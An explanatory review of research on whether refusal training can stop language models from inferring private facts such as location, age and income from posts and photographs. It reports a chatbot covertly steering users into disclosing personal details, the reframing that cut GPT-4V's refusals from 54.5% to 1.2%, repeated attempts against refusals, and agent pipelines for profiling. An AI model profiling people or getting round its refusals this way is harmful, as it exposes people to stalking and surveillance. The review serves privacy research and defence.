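# Can refusal training stop a language model from inferring private facts from harmless text?

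## What does it mean to infer a private fact from harmless text?

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as age, home city or income, from text that does not state it. People have always done this, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do it far more cheaply. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of the problem, gives the example of a commuter who complains online about an intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment doesn't mention a city, but GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne.

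The inference starts from a cue, the phrase "hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver turning right first pulls over to the left, waits for the lights to change, and then crosses all the other lanes. General knowledge, none of it about the commuter, links the cue to a place. Few cities have this rule for cars, and the best-known is Melbourne, where it keeps the middle of the road clear for trams. The result is a ranked set of guesses. Cyclists in Copenhagen and scooter riders in Taipei make the same turn, but someone who writes in English and uses the Australian name for it more likely lives in Melbourne. Staab and colleagues therefore asked each model in their experiments for its top three guesses about each attribute, in order, with its reasoning.

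Other cues in their collection work the same way (the published examples are synthetic, modelled on real comments). Someone who watched the 1969 moon landing while in first grade was born around 1963. A Swiss student who had to do obligatory service between school and university is probably male, because Switzerland conscripts only men. Such inferences don't require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports inferring sensitive traits from Reddit comments with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. But a classifier of that kind needs labelled examples for every trait it predicts, while a language model needs only the text and an instruction.

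*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally defines the attacker's aim. Each user *u* has written a text *t* and has true attribute values, listed as *y*. The attacker wraps *t* in an instruction *P* and passes it to a model *M*, whose parameters stay fixed. The attack succeeds to the extent that the output *M*(*P*(*t*)) matches *y* across all attributes and users.

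A model's inference is a guess, even when it sounds like a finding. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six leading models misjudging authors' ages, with poorly calibrated confidence, on texts chosen because their style doesn't fit the stereotype for the author's age. *DAIQ* (2025) describes models assigning gender and other traits to people based only on how a question is worded, which reflects the models' prior associations more than anything about the person. Wrong guesses also cause harm, because anyone who acts on one acts against the wrong person.

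### Neither memorisation nor, yet, a name

Much of the research on privacy in language models concerns memorisation, a different problem in which a model repeats passages from its training data, sometimes including names and telephone numbers. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out that a model cannot have memorised text that was not in its training data. They therefore test for memorisation by comparing passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it. When one open model completed Wikipedia passages, it reproduced short endings (ten tokens, which are words or word fragments) from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside, and the matches from outside were only predictable prose.

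The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer who leaves the commuter's comments out of the training data has dealt with memorisation of those comments. The inference still goes through, because the attacker supplies the comments when asking the question. Staab and colleagues checked that their own results did not rest on memorisation. They took the 720 longest comments in their Reddit dataset, gave models the first part of each and asked for the rest. The close matches turned out to be things like well-known jokes and the addresses of popular websites. (They could not run this check on Anthropic's models.)

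Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between a model serving as a data store and as an inference engine. They sorted 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning from 2016 to 2025 and put 48.4% under training data leakage and 5.8% under inferring attributes from text, images and similar data. Some of the older papers use "attribute inference" to mean recovering facts about the people whose records trained a model, which belongs under training data leakage.

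Re-identification goes further than attribute inference: it links an anonymous or pseudonymous text or record to a named person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, break it into two steps, building a profile from someone's posts and then matching the profile to a known identity. A profile narrows the field quickly. Melbourne has roughly five million residents. Knowing the commuter's sex leaves about 2.5 million, and an age known to within a decade leaves perhaps 350,000. If one person in a thousand has the commuter's occupation, that leaves about 350 people, and a former employer or an unusual hobby may settle the matter. (This treats the attributes as independent, which they are not, but the general shape is right.)

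Errors compound along the same chain. If five inferences are each right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. This makes the matching step important, because it lets the attacker check the profile against a real person and throw out bad guesses.

### What refusal training changes

Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline certain kinds of request. A base model, which has had only its main training on text, mostly continues whatever it receives. Developers collect requests that the model should decline, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model's parameters until the refusal becomes a likely continuation. For a request *x* and a refusal with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training lowers −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), which is small when the model gives each successive token of the refusal a high probability. The dataset doesn't have to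 be huge. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on psychologically informed refusals, trained a model on 7,019 pairs of request and response, with a passage of machine-written reasoning before each response.

This kind of imitation includes no examples of what to avoid. Preference training, which commonly follows, adds them by pairing each request with a preferred answer and a rejected one. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. If the request is to guess where a stranger lives, the preferred answer might be a polite refusal and the rejected one "Melbourne".

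Training on refusals can also teach a model to decline legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal, so developers mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used 16,000 ordinary requests and 4,000 safety-related ones for imitation training, and trained separate copies of the same base models on preferences. On one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, imitation training cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 65.5% to 34.3%, and preference training cut it to 1.2%. But both methods increased refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, from 6.0% in the base model to 59.6% with imitation training and 34.4% with preference training. The requests concerned harm in general, so these figures don't predict the rates for privacy.

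Refusal training seems to leave the underlying ability mostly unchanged. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies models trained to decline questions about an image when the image does not support an answer. Two of the training methods raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%, while changes in scores on a general test were indistinguishable from zero. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) conclude from experiments on three open models that refusal training suppresses the expression of refused information but leaves much of that information in the model.

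However, refusal training can damage ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse unsafe questions and questions beyond their knowledge in two separate rounds, and one order of the rounds substantially reduced general capability and correct answers. Because the damage was general, this is a poor way to remove one particular skill, and it makes the model less useful to everyone else.

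Refusal also requires a request, and a model may make some inferences without one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a language model makes about its user during a conversation. It is uncertain how far models hold such profiles. Earlier researchers had predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from the internal activity of a Llama 2 model, but *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that simple counts of words and letter sequences in the same conversations predict those attributes almost as well. The earlier result therefore does not establish whether the model holds a profile of its user.

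### Three places for a limit

Refusal training is a behavioural limit, meaning a safeguard that changes what a model says or agrees to do but leaves its abilities in place. A model trained this way would decline to guess where the commuter lives, but if asked, it would still explain what a hook turn is and which city is famous for it.

A capability-level limit makes the model unable to do the task. Developers might leave data out of training, or use unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. This is awkward because a tourist renting a car in Melbourne needs to know the same fact about hook turns that lets the model place the commuter there.

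Other limits can come from outside the model, through the wording of the text, access to it, or the law. The commuter could have written "waiting to turn". The forum could make its archive harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest capping how fast programs can request user data, detecting automated scraping, and restricting mass export. The law can regulate what people do with an inference. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) argue that an inference that indirectly reveals someone's health can fall into the regulation's specially protected categories even though nobody has repeated a record.

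KC and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which disclosure rules fail to prevent such harm. A cancer survivor who is legally entitled not to declare the old diagnosis asks a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Under their assumptions, each step is lawful on its own.

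### Who asks, and what containment requires

Lermen and colleagues worry about governments hunting for dissidents, scammers who want to tailor their approach to each target, hostile groups looking for useful employees to befriend, and stalkers. A chatbot's operator might also seek private facts about its users. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that kept up a friendly conversation while steering users towards remarks from which it could infer where they lived.

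Many people have good reasons to ask the same thing. A forum moderator may need to judge whether a user is a child. A historian with an unsigned letter wants to know what sort of person wrote it, and where and when. Someone about to post under a pseudonym may want to know what a stranger could infer from the draft, and a model that refuses to answer makes that person's privacy worse.

Marketers are a harder case. According to *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), inferring demographics from online behaviour has been a foundation of commercial digital advertising for more than two decades. The practice is often lawful, but many of the people profiled would rather it stopped. Whether refusing a marketer's request is harmful or beneficial depends on the law and on what those people agreed to.

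A moderator and a stalker can paste in the same comments and ask, in the same words, how old the writer is. Their purposes differ, but the model usually cannot check them, so any limit on its behaviour will have trouble separating the two requests.

A limit on a model contains the danger if a determined person with ordinary resources gains little from the model and honest users lose little. Both conditions are necessary, because a model could meet the first by refusing every question about people, which would make it useless to historians, or the second by refusing nothing.

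"Determined" means willing to rephrase and try again after a refusal. "Ordinary resources" means a modest budget and standard access to commercial or freely downloadable models, without a research laboratory. This describes a realistic attacker. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for an automated search that could take a human investigator hours, and they judge their methods within reach of "moderately resourced adversaries".

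The gain from using a model has to be measured against what the same person could do by hand with a search engine and some patience. If it were measured against a rival model that answers freely, a model that never refused would pass, because it would add nothing to what the rival already offers.

The number of targets matters too. Someone fixated on a single person may be willing to spend a week searching, so a refusal that adds an hour hardly hinders them. For someone profiling ten thousand accounts, an extra hour on each would cost $200,000 at the $20 an hour that Staab and colleagues assume for human labour. That would be a serious obstacle, unless a single hour of work could get past the refusal for all ten thousand accounts.

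## How accurately do models infer private facts?

In the 2023 study by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's first guess about a Reddit user was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Many later experiments copy this study's design.

The researchers took a random sample of 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They used only 381 forums where personal details were likely to come up, such as those about particular cities or parenting. They then read each profile and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, current location and place of birth. They did all the labelling themselves to avoid passing personal data to contractors, and it took about 112 hours. Labellers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine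 in hard cases, while the models saw only the comments and their dates.

Labellers gave each label two scores from 1 to 5, one for how certain they were and one for how hard the inference was. The main results use the 1,066 of the 1,184 labels that had a certainty of at least 3. At hardness level 1, the text almost states the fact, as when a PhD student mentions having a master's degree. The moon-landing comment is at level 2 if the writer mentions being six at the time, and at level 3 if the writer says only that they were in first grade. Level 4 inferences often require a search. One level 5 example, where the answer is Athens, mentions childhood outings to ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

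Just over a quarter of the labels were at level 1, so part of the test isn't strictly attribute inference. But GPT-4's high scores didn't depend on those labels. On five of the attributes, it scored 85% at level 1 and 78% to 84% at levels 2 to 4.

It did all this for about $20, in under half an hour. At $20 an hour, the human labelling would have cost about $2,250, or roughly a hundred times as much. (The comparison of times is a little generous to GPT-4, since it sets eight requests running in parallel against one person working alone. But an attacker can run requests in parallel too.)

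### What the labels can show

The accuracy figures measure how often the model agreed with a careful reader's guesses about Reddit users, which nobody checked with the users themselves. Staab and colleagues labelled about a quarter of the data twice. Where both labellers were at least fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222. Some of GPT-4's measured error is therefore probably error or vagueness in the labels. If a label is wrong, a correct guess is counted as an error, and a model that makes the same wrong assumption as the labeller is counted as correct.

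The labellers also left many attributes blank. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the test covers 1,066 of them, or 26%. Labellers could assign an income to only 53 people. The 85.5% is therefore accuracy on facts that a careful human could find. GPT-4's accuracy on the other three quarters is unknown. It might infer facts that a person missed, or it might make them up.

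One smaller test in the same study avoids the problem because its labels don't come from readers. It uses tweets from a 2018 competition in which researchers trained programs to identify the author's gender. GPT-4, with no training for the task, got 90.2% of 1,900 authors right, while the best competitor had scored 82.2%. The two figures come from different samples of authors, but the 8-point gap is much larger than those between the top competitors.

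### Why stripping out names and places helps so little

Removing personal details from text before sharing it makes GPT-4 less accurate at inferring the writer's location, but its guesses are still often right. Staab and colleagues ran all the comments through a commercial anonymiser from Microsoft, which replaced any person, place, organisation, event, date, age, number or sum of money it detected with asterisks. They set it to remove even words it detected with low confidence. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

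An anonymiser of this kind looks for words that name or number something. It would remove "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", regional slang, or a remark about compulsory service before university. Its effect therefore depends on whether the clue is a name or number. At hardness level 1, where the answer is usually in the words themselves, accuracy fell by 41 points. It fell by 19 points at level 2 and 14 at level 3. At level 4 it fell by 32 points, because those cases often depend on looking up a name, such as that of a local event, and the anonymiser removes names.

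At level 5 the drop was under 8 points, but going by the counts in the study's appendix, this figure rests on only 13 labels, which means GPT-4 went from nine right answers to eight. The first three levels had at least 95 labels each and are better evidence that the anonymiser works best on text that any reader would have known to censor.

### Drawing facts out, and the effect of model size

Staab and colleagues simulated a GPT-4 chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out each user's location, age and sex. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so GPT-4 also played the users, working from 20 invented profiles with instructions not to reveal those three facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex).

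It's unclear how well these results apply to real users. The researchers told the simulated users to make their answers strongly reflect their profiles, so they may have revealed more than a wary person would. The 67.9% accuracy for sex isn't impressive, since random guessing would be right about half the time. The location figure is more worrying because the chatbot could have named anywhere in the world.

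Larger models also did better in the study. Llama-2 is a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The version with 7 billion parameters was right 51% of the time, and the version with 70 billion was right 66% of the time. Nobody had trained either model to profile people. The skill seems to come with general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that newer models should be better at it.

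### What newer models score

Staab and colleagues kept their Reddit data private, so Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a public substitute, SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They invented 300 people, had language models play them in simulated forum threads, and labelled the resulting 7,823 comments by hand. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 76% on SynthPAI, the best of 18 models. Scores were about ten points lower than on the real Reddit data, partly because real people sometimes say outright where they live, which the simulated people were instructed not to do.

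SynthPAI's big advantage is that the truth about each invented person is known in advance. The human labels matched it 83% of the time and were wrong or imprecise the rest of the time. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept only the labels that matched, so the finished test leaves out the cases where the text would mislead a careful reader. A model seems most likely to go wrong in those cases too.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, used SynthPAI to test a more elaborate method. They split the work among four agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions, instead of giving a model all of someone's posts with one prompt. One agent plans, one fetches posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details with the evidence for each, and one resolves contradictions. The table compares their results for GPT-5 with those for GPT-4,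 measured as the percentage of first guesses that were right.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-4, SynthPAI (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | GPT-5, SynthPAI, one prompt (Du and colleagues) | GPT-5, SynthPAI, four agents (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
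| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

With a single prompt, GPT-5 scored less than five points higher than GPT-4 on every attribute, even though it is a much stronger model. The gain may be inflated, because SynthPAI had been public for a year when GPT-5 came out and could have been in its training data. The agents added much more, up to 19 points for occupation.

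*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* reports similar results for the stronger models. Before any defence was applied, GPT-4o scored 70.6% on SynthPAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer Google model, scored 67.5%. Progress was clearer among small models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which runs on a good laptop, scored 54.5%, about ten points more than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Strong models may be approaching the limit of what can be inferred from the comments, while small ones still have room to improve.

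Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-4o on SynthPAI with a single prompt and got 88.7%, 18 points above the other figure for the same model. They used a filtered set of 700 labels and a more lenient scoring rule. An age range counted as right if it included the true age, and a location could count if it was right at a coarser level. Under that rule, the four agents of Du and colleagues scored 88.3%, no better than the single prompt, so it's unclear how much of the agents' advantage is real.

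The most convincing recent results concern real people whose attributes researchers could check without guessing from the posts. Du and colleagues collected tweets by academics and PhD students, masked names, places and organisations, and checked the models' inferences against their home pages. GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time for academics and 91% for students. The figures for Llama 3, which an attacker can run on their own hardware, were 83% and 84%. The people in this sample write about their work and have public home pages, so they are probably easier to profile than most.

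Khan and colleagues tested inference on 208 Reddit users whose profile tags gave their age and sex, after removing comments that disclosed either directly. The users' histories averaged 450 comments, compared with 11 in the original study. GPT-4o with a single prompt got 92.1% right under the lenient rule, but failed on seven users whose histories were too long to process. The four agents finished for only 144 users. Khan and colleagues' own method, which first turns the posts into a network of linked facts, finished for all 208 and got 84.6% right.

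The method also cites the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of a user's history. GPT-4o recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. A long history is dangerous largely because it's likely to contain a few revealing posts, which the writer may not recognize.

Conversations with a chatbot contain similar evidence. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 inferred about users from their own conversations. The inferences scored high in 90% of cases for the languages users used and 80% for their interests. Regular chats readily reveal both, and accuracy varied across the other attributes.

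### Linking anonymous documents to an author

A model can also judge whether two texts have the same author without inferring anything else about that person. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to compare one anonymous text with a large pool of others. A quick search first removes the least similar texts. The rest are split into small groups, and the model picks the text in each group that is most likely to share an author with the anonymous one. The winners are regrouped and compared again until a shortlist remains. With groups of ten, three rounds reduce 10,000 candidates to ten.

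In tests on anonymised peer reviews, the method found texts by the same author in pools of tens of thousands, with accuracy well above chance. Chance accuracy is close to zero in a pool that size, so a method could score well above it and still fail most of the time. But a shortlist of possible matches is useful to someone willing to check it by hand.

Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, set the easier task of picking a paper's author from five candidates, given only the title and abstract. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, was right 42% of the time, and twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time. Picking at random would be right 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance. Its fourfold lead over the researchers overstates its ability because they did worse than chance.

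The model's success also depended on who the other candidates were. When they were random authors from unrelated fields, its shortlist averaged 1.82 names and included the right one 84% of the time. When they were the authors whose research was closest to the true author's, the shortlist averaged 2.78 names and included the right one 51.5% of the time, compared with about 56% for a random shortlist of that length. This suggests the model was mostly recognising topics.

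Speech is a better test of whether people can be identified by how they use words. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models podcast transcripts, without the audio, and asked whether two samples came from the same speaker. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches are as common as missed ones; guessing gives 50%. GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 had rates between 25% and 29% when the samples came from different episodes. The rates rose to between 32% and 35% when all the samples came from the same episode and the topic was less help. The models did better than guessing, but someone who relied on them to judge a single pair of transcripts would often be wrong. Linking texts also doesn't identify who produced them, which requires matching the texts to a known person, as Lermen and colleagues study.

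### Hard attributes and confident errors

Income has the lowest accuracy in every column of the table. People rarely write about their salaries, and the tests divide income into broad bands, so a reasonable estimate near a boundary can fall in the wrong band. In the original study, GPT-4 often chose "low income" for people the labellers had marked as having no income, and its accuracy on income rose to 87% when its second guess was also counted.

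Age is difficult in a different way, because the writer's style can point in the wrong direction. It did worst in the podcast study, where models trying to tell whether two speakers belonged to the same age group scored close to chance. (The age labels there came from software that estimates age from the voice, and human listeners agreed with it only 64% of the time, so bad labels may explain part of the result.)

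People may misjudge which attributes are hard for a model to infer. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people which of eight attributes a language model could infer from a text. Location was the easiest for them to anticipate and occupation the hardest, but the agents running GPT-5 did best on occupation.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* shows how inferences from style can go wrong. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, handwrote answers to an exam question about happiness. The youngest wrote the most formal and guarded answer, and the oldest wrote about ice hockey. Six models had to match the answers to the three writers, where random guessing would get a third right. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%, but their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed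 the teenager's answer to an adult nine times out of ten.

An attacker wouldn't normally have a list of three possible ages to choose from. Without that list, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated the teenager's age closely enough a third of the time, and the three weakest never did. Claude Fable 5's accuracy on the matching task fell from 94% to 69% when it was told that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. A reminder that people adjust their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no measurable effect on the weakest three.

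The study used only three deliberately untypical texts and had no human comparison, so it can't show how often models make this kind of mistake. The larger benchmarks can't show this either, because the Reddit labels would count a mistake as correct if the labeller had made it too, and SynthPAI excludes the people its labellers misjudged. A model could score high on both and still be systematically wrong about people who write unlike others of their age or background.

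Models also guess when they have very little information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models that can look up accounts on X. The models guessed users' demographics even for suspended accounts, where they could see only a name and a profile picture. Similarly, *DAIQ* found that models will assign traits to someone based on the wording of a single question.

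An attacker could try to avoid wrong inferences by keeping only the confident ones. Du and colleagues checked 1,000 of their agents' inferences about real Reddit users, and every one with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 looked right to both checkers. But about 98% of the inferences scored that high, so the scores did almost nothing to distinguish between them, and the checkers had no independent record of the truth. In the exam study, where the writers had recorded their ages, only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, and the link was weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so keeping only their most confident guesses would have lowered accuracy on that task.

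## How often do models refuse, and do the refusals hold?

In the 2023 experiments on Reddit comments, models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests to infer private facts from text. Models refused more often in later experiments with photographs, but rewording the request got past most of those refusals. Refusal training covers only the requests that a developer has decided a model should decline.

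### What developers want their models to decline

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. Its privacy rule has the highest authority, so neither a user nor a company building on the model can switch it off. The model must not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. What counts as private depends partly on context. A model should give out the office telephone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal number. It should also list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, and OpenAI marks refusing that request as a mistake.

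That version dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of both revisions in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention privacy, though both mention small edits elsewhere.

The examples under the privacy rule all concern looking people up. The one closest to inference is a request for the email addresses, home addresses and social security numbers of everyone at a company called Acme. In one answer that OpenAI marks as wrong, the model collects employees' names, guesses email addresses from them, and sends test messages to see which ones work. Placing the commuter in Melbourne differs because the user supplies the text and asks what can be inferred from it. The privacy rule could cover that request, since someone's home city can be private, but no example shows whether it does.

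An exception elsewhere in the document makes this harder to settle. OpenAI wants models to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content the user has supplied, even if the output would normally be prohibited. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. The reasoning is that someone who already has the content gains little from a new arrangement of it. That holds for the directory, which already contains every phone number in the table, but not for the commuter's comment, because the user doesn't yet know that it points to Melbourne.

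Under the exception, the model should output only material drawn from what the user supplied and should not infer the missing parts of disallowed content. But a complaint about an intersection isn't disallowed content. If "drawn from" excluded every conclusion the text doesn't state, a model couldn't tell a historian roughly when someone wrote an unsigned letter.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a set of rules for users, comes closer to the subject. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, last detected a change to it in October 2026. One clause forbids users to identify, unmask or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity, or to compile dossiers on people, in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. This covers re-identification by a stalker and would cover the search for the commuter's home.

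It's less clear whether the policy covers guesses about someone's age or income. It forbids using Claude in systems that infer people's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as images of their faces. That clause doesn't cover the same inferences from what people write. Other clauses might, such as the ban on collecting health data without permission, depending on whether inferring data counts as collecting it. The policy allows content moderation and journalism as long as they don't serve one of the forbidden purposes.

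A rule about purposes is hard to turn into refusals, because the model usually receives only the request. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse when the user reveals an illicit aim, even if they would give the same information in another context. When the aim is unclear and no other rule applies, they should typically assume the best and comply. They should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but not for a user who wants to know how much explosive to buy. Applied to attribute inference, these instructions would lead a model to refuse a user who mentions stalking someone, but to give a stalker who doesn't mention it the same answer as the forum moderator.

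Anthropic relies on the model to enforce its policy, but it also monitors how people use its products. It can warn users, slow down their access or suspend their accounts. Monitoring an account over weeks may reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single request.

### Refusals of text inference

In their experiment on Reddit comments, Staab and colleagues found that Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7% of requests and Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8%. Meta's Llama 2 models and OpenAI's models never refused.

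Google's figure may have little to do with privacy. Many of PaLM 2's refusals came in response to comments on sensitive topics, such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. Such a filter reacts to the subject of the comments, regardless of what the user wants to know about their writer. It doesn't protect the commuter complaining about an intersection, and it may block someone who wants help replying to a post about abuse.

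Staab and colleagues concluded that developers had not trained their models to decline these requests, because research on refusals had concentrated on directly harmful and offensive content. The wording of the requests may also have kept the refusal rate low. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) worded their requests to avoid refusals, and they describe this wording as similar to that of the 2023 study. A blunt request to profile a stranger might have been refused more often. The 0% refusal rate therefore shows that a researcher could get an answer every time, which is what matters for a determined attacker, but it isn't a good estimate of how often a casual user would have been refused.

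Before publishing, Staab and colleagues sent their data and results to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Two years later, models still seem to refuse few requests to infer private facts from text, at least as researchers word them. GPT-5 scored 93.2% for sex in Du and colleagues' single-prompt test, so it refused at most about 7% of those questions, unless the researchers left refusals out of the count.

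### The same photographs, with the question reworded

Tömekçe and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the Reddit study, studied the same problem in photographs. They collected pictures posted on Reddit and looked for ones that revealed something about the person without showing them. In one example, a football team's logo on a dormitory room wall suggests that the student is from Wisconsin. Fewer than 10% of the labels came from pictures showing any part of a person, so a safeguard that looked for faces would rarely have applied.

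The researchers labelled each picture from the image alone, using search engines where necessary. They then read up to 100 of the poster's most recent comments and threw out any label the comments contradicted. This is a better check than the Reddit text study had, though a wrong label could still remain if the poster never mentioned the subject. The final 554 labels cover age, sex, income, education, occupation, relationship status, place of residence and where the picture was taken.

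They put these questions to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. When they asked plainly, it refused 54.5% of the time and got 20.6% right. When they reframed the task without changing the pictures or the facts they asked for, it refused 1.2% of the time and got 76.0% right. Adding guidance on how to reason about the pictures reduced refusals to zero and raised accuracy to 77.6%.

GPT-4V's parameters were the same throughout, so it could already do the task when it was refusing. Someone who tested it only with plain questions would have concluded that it was bad at reading photographs, because it failed on about four in five. A test of a refusing model measures ability and willingness together, and the tester can separate them only by also trying to get past the refusals. The guidance on reasoning added only 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error that Tömekçe and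 colleagues give for the final score (74.1% to 81.1%).

Refusals explain only part of GPT-4V's lower accuracy under the plain wording. It refused 54.5% of the plain questions and answered 20.6% correctly. Even if it would have got every refused question right, its accuracy would have been 75.1%, slightly below the 76.0% it reached after the reframing, so the reframing must also have improved some answers to questions it had not refused. If refusals count as wrong answers, GPT-4V was right on about 45% of the plain questions it did answer, compared with about 77% after the reframing.

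Part of the reason may be that the researchers counted only replies that cited safety as refusals. If a model said that nobody could tell the owner's age from a picture of a kitchen, that would count as a wrong answer, even if refusal training had produced it. Models may also have answered plain questions less carefully. Either way, the number of explicit refusals is a poor measure of how much a model is withholding.

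Once the refusals were bypassed, GPT-4V could help by recognising when a detail was too small to read and identifying the part of the picture to enlarge. In one example, it picked out a document in someone's kitchen, which turned out to be a Colorado tax form. An automated version of this zooming raised the model's accuracy on precise places of residence by 6.5 points.

The researchers reused the same reframing text for all the pictures. Someone profiling ten thousand accounts would likewise need to get around refusals only once, and the profiling itself would be cheap. Running the whole dataset through GPT-4V cost $12 and took five minutes, while labelling it by hand had taken about 40 hours, worth $1,400 at the researchers' rates.

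GPT-4V's refusals fell much more heavily on people who had no reason to look for a way round them. Someone who wonders where an old family photograph was taken will probably ask plainly, and GPT-4V refused most plain questions. An attacker who has learned to reframe the task would be refused about once in 80 questions.

Better refusals from GPT-4V would have had a limited effect. Even if it had refused every question in every wording, an attacker could have switched to CogAgent-VQA, the best open-weight model in the study, and lost about 11 points of accuracy. CogAgent-VQA scored 66.4% and refused so rarely that an attacker would not have needed to remove its refusals first.

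Tömekçe and colleagues still suggest that companies use these findings to train stronger refusals. They warn that this may be hard without making models less useful, because the models that are best at inferring private facts are also best at understanding pictures in general.

### Newer models and the location of a photograph

Refusals have become more common on one kind of request since GPT-4V came out in 2023. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on finding where a photograph was taken. They asked for coordinates, for a full address, and for a full address with guidance on how to reason towards it, and measured how often the reply gave away a location.

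Claude Opus 4.5 refused 29.03% of the requests for coordinates. It complied more often with less direct requests, such as the one for an address with guidance on reasoning, but still refused some of them. A street address would help a stalker find someone at least as much as coordinates would, so the refusals seem to depend more on how a request looks than on what the answer would disclose.

A 29% success rate is a real obstacle for someone who asks once and gives up. It is a smaller one for someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, four attempts would produce a location about 75% of the time. (Attempts on the same photograph are probably not independent, because some photographs may trigger a refusal every time, so the true figure is likely to be lower.)

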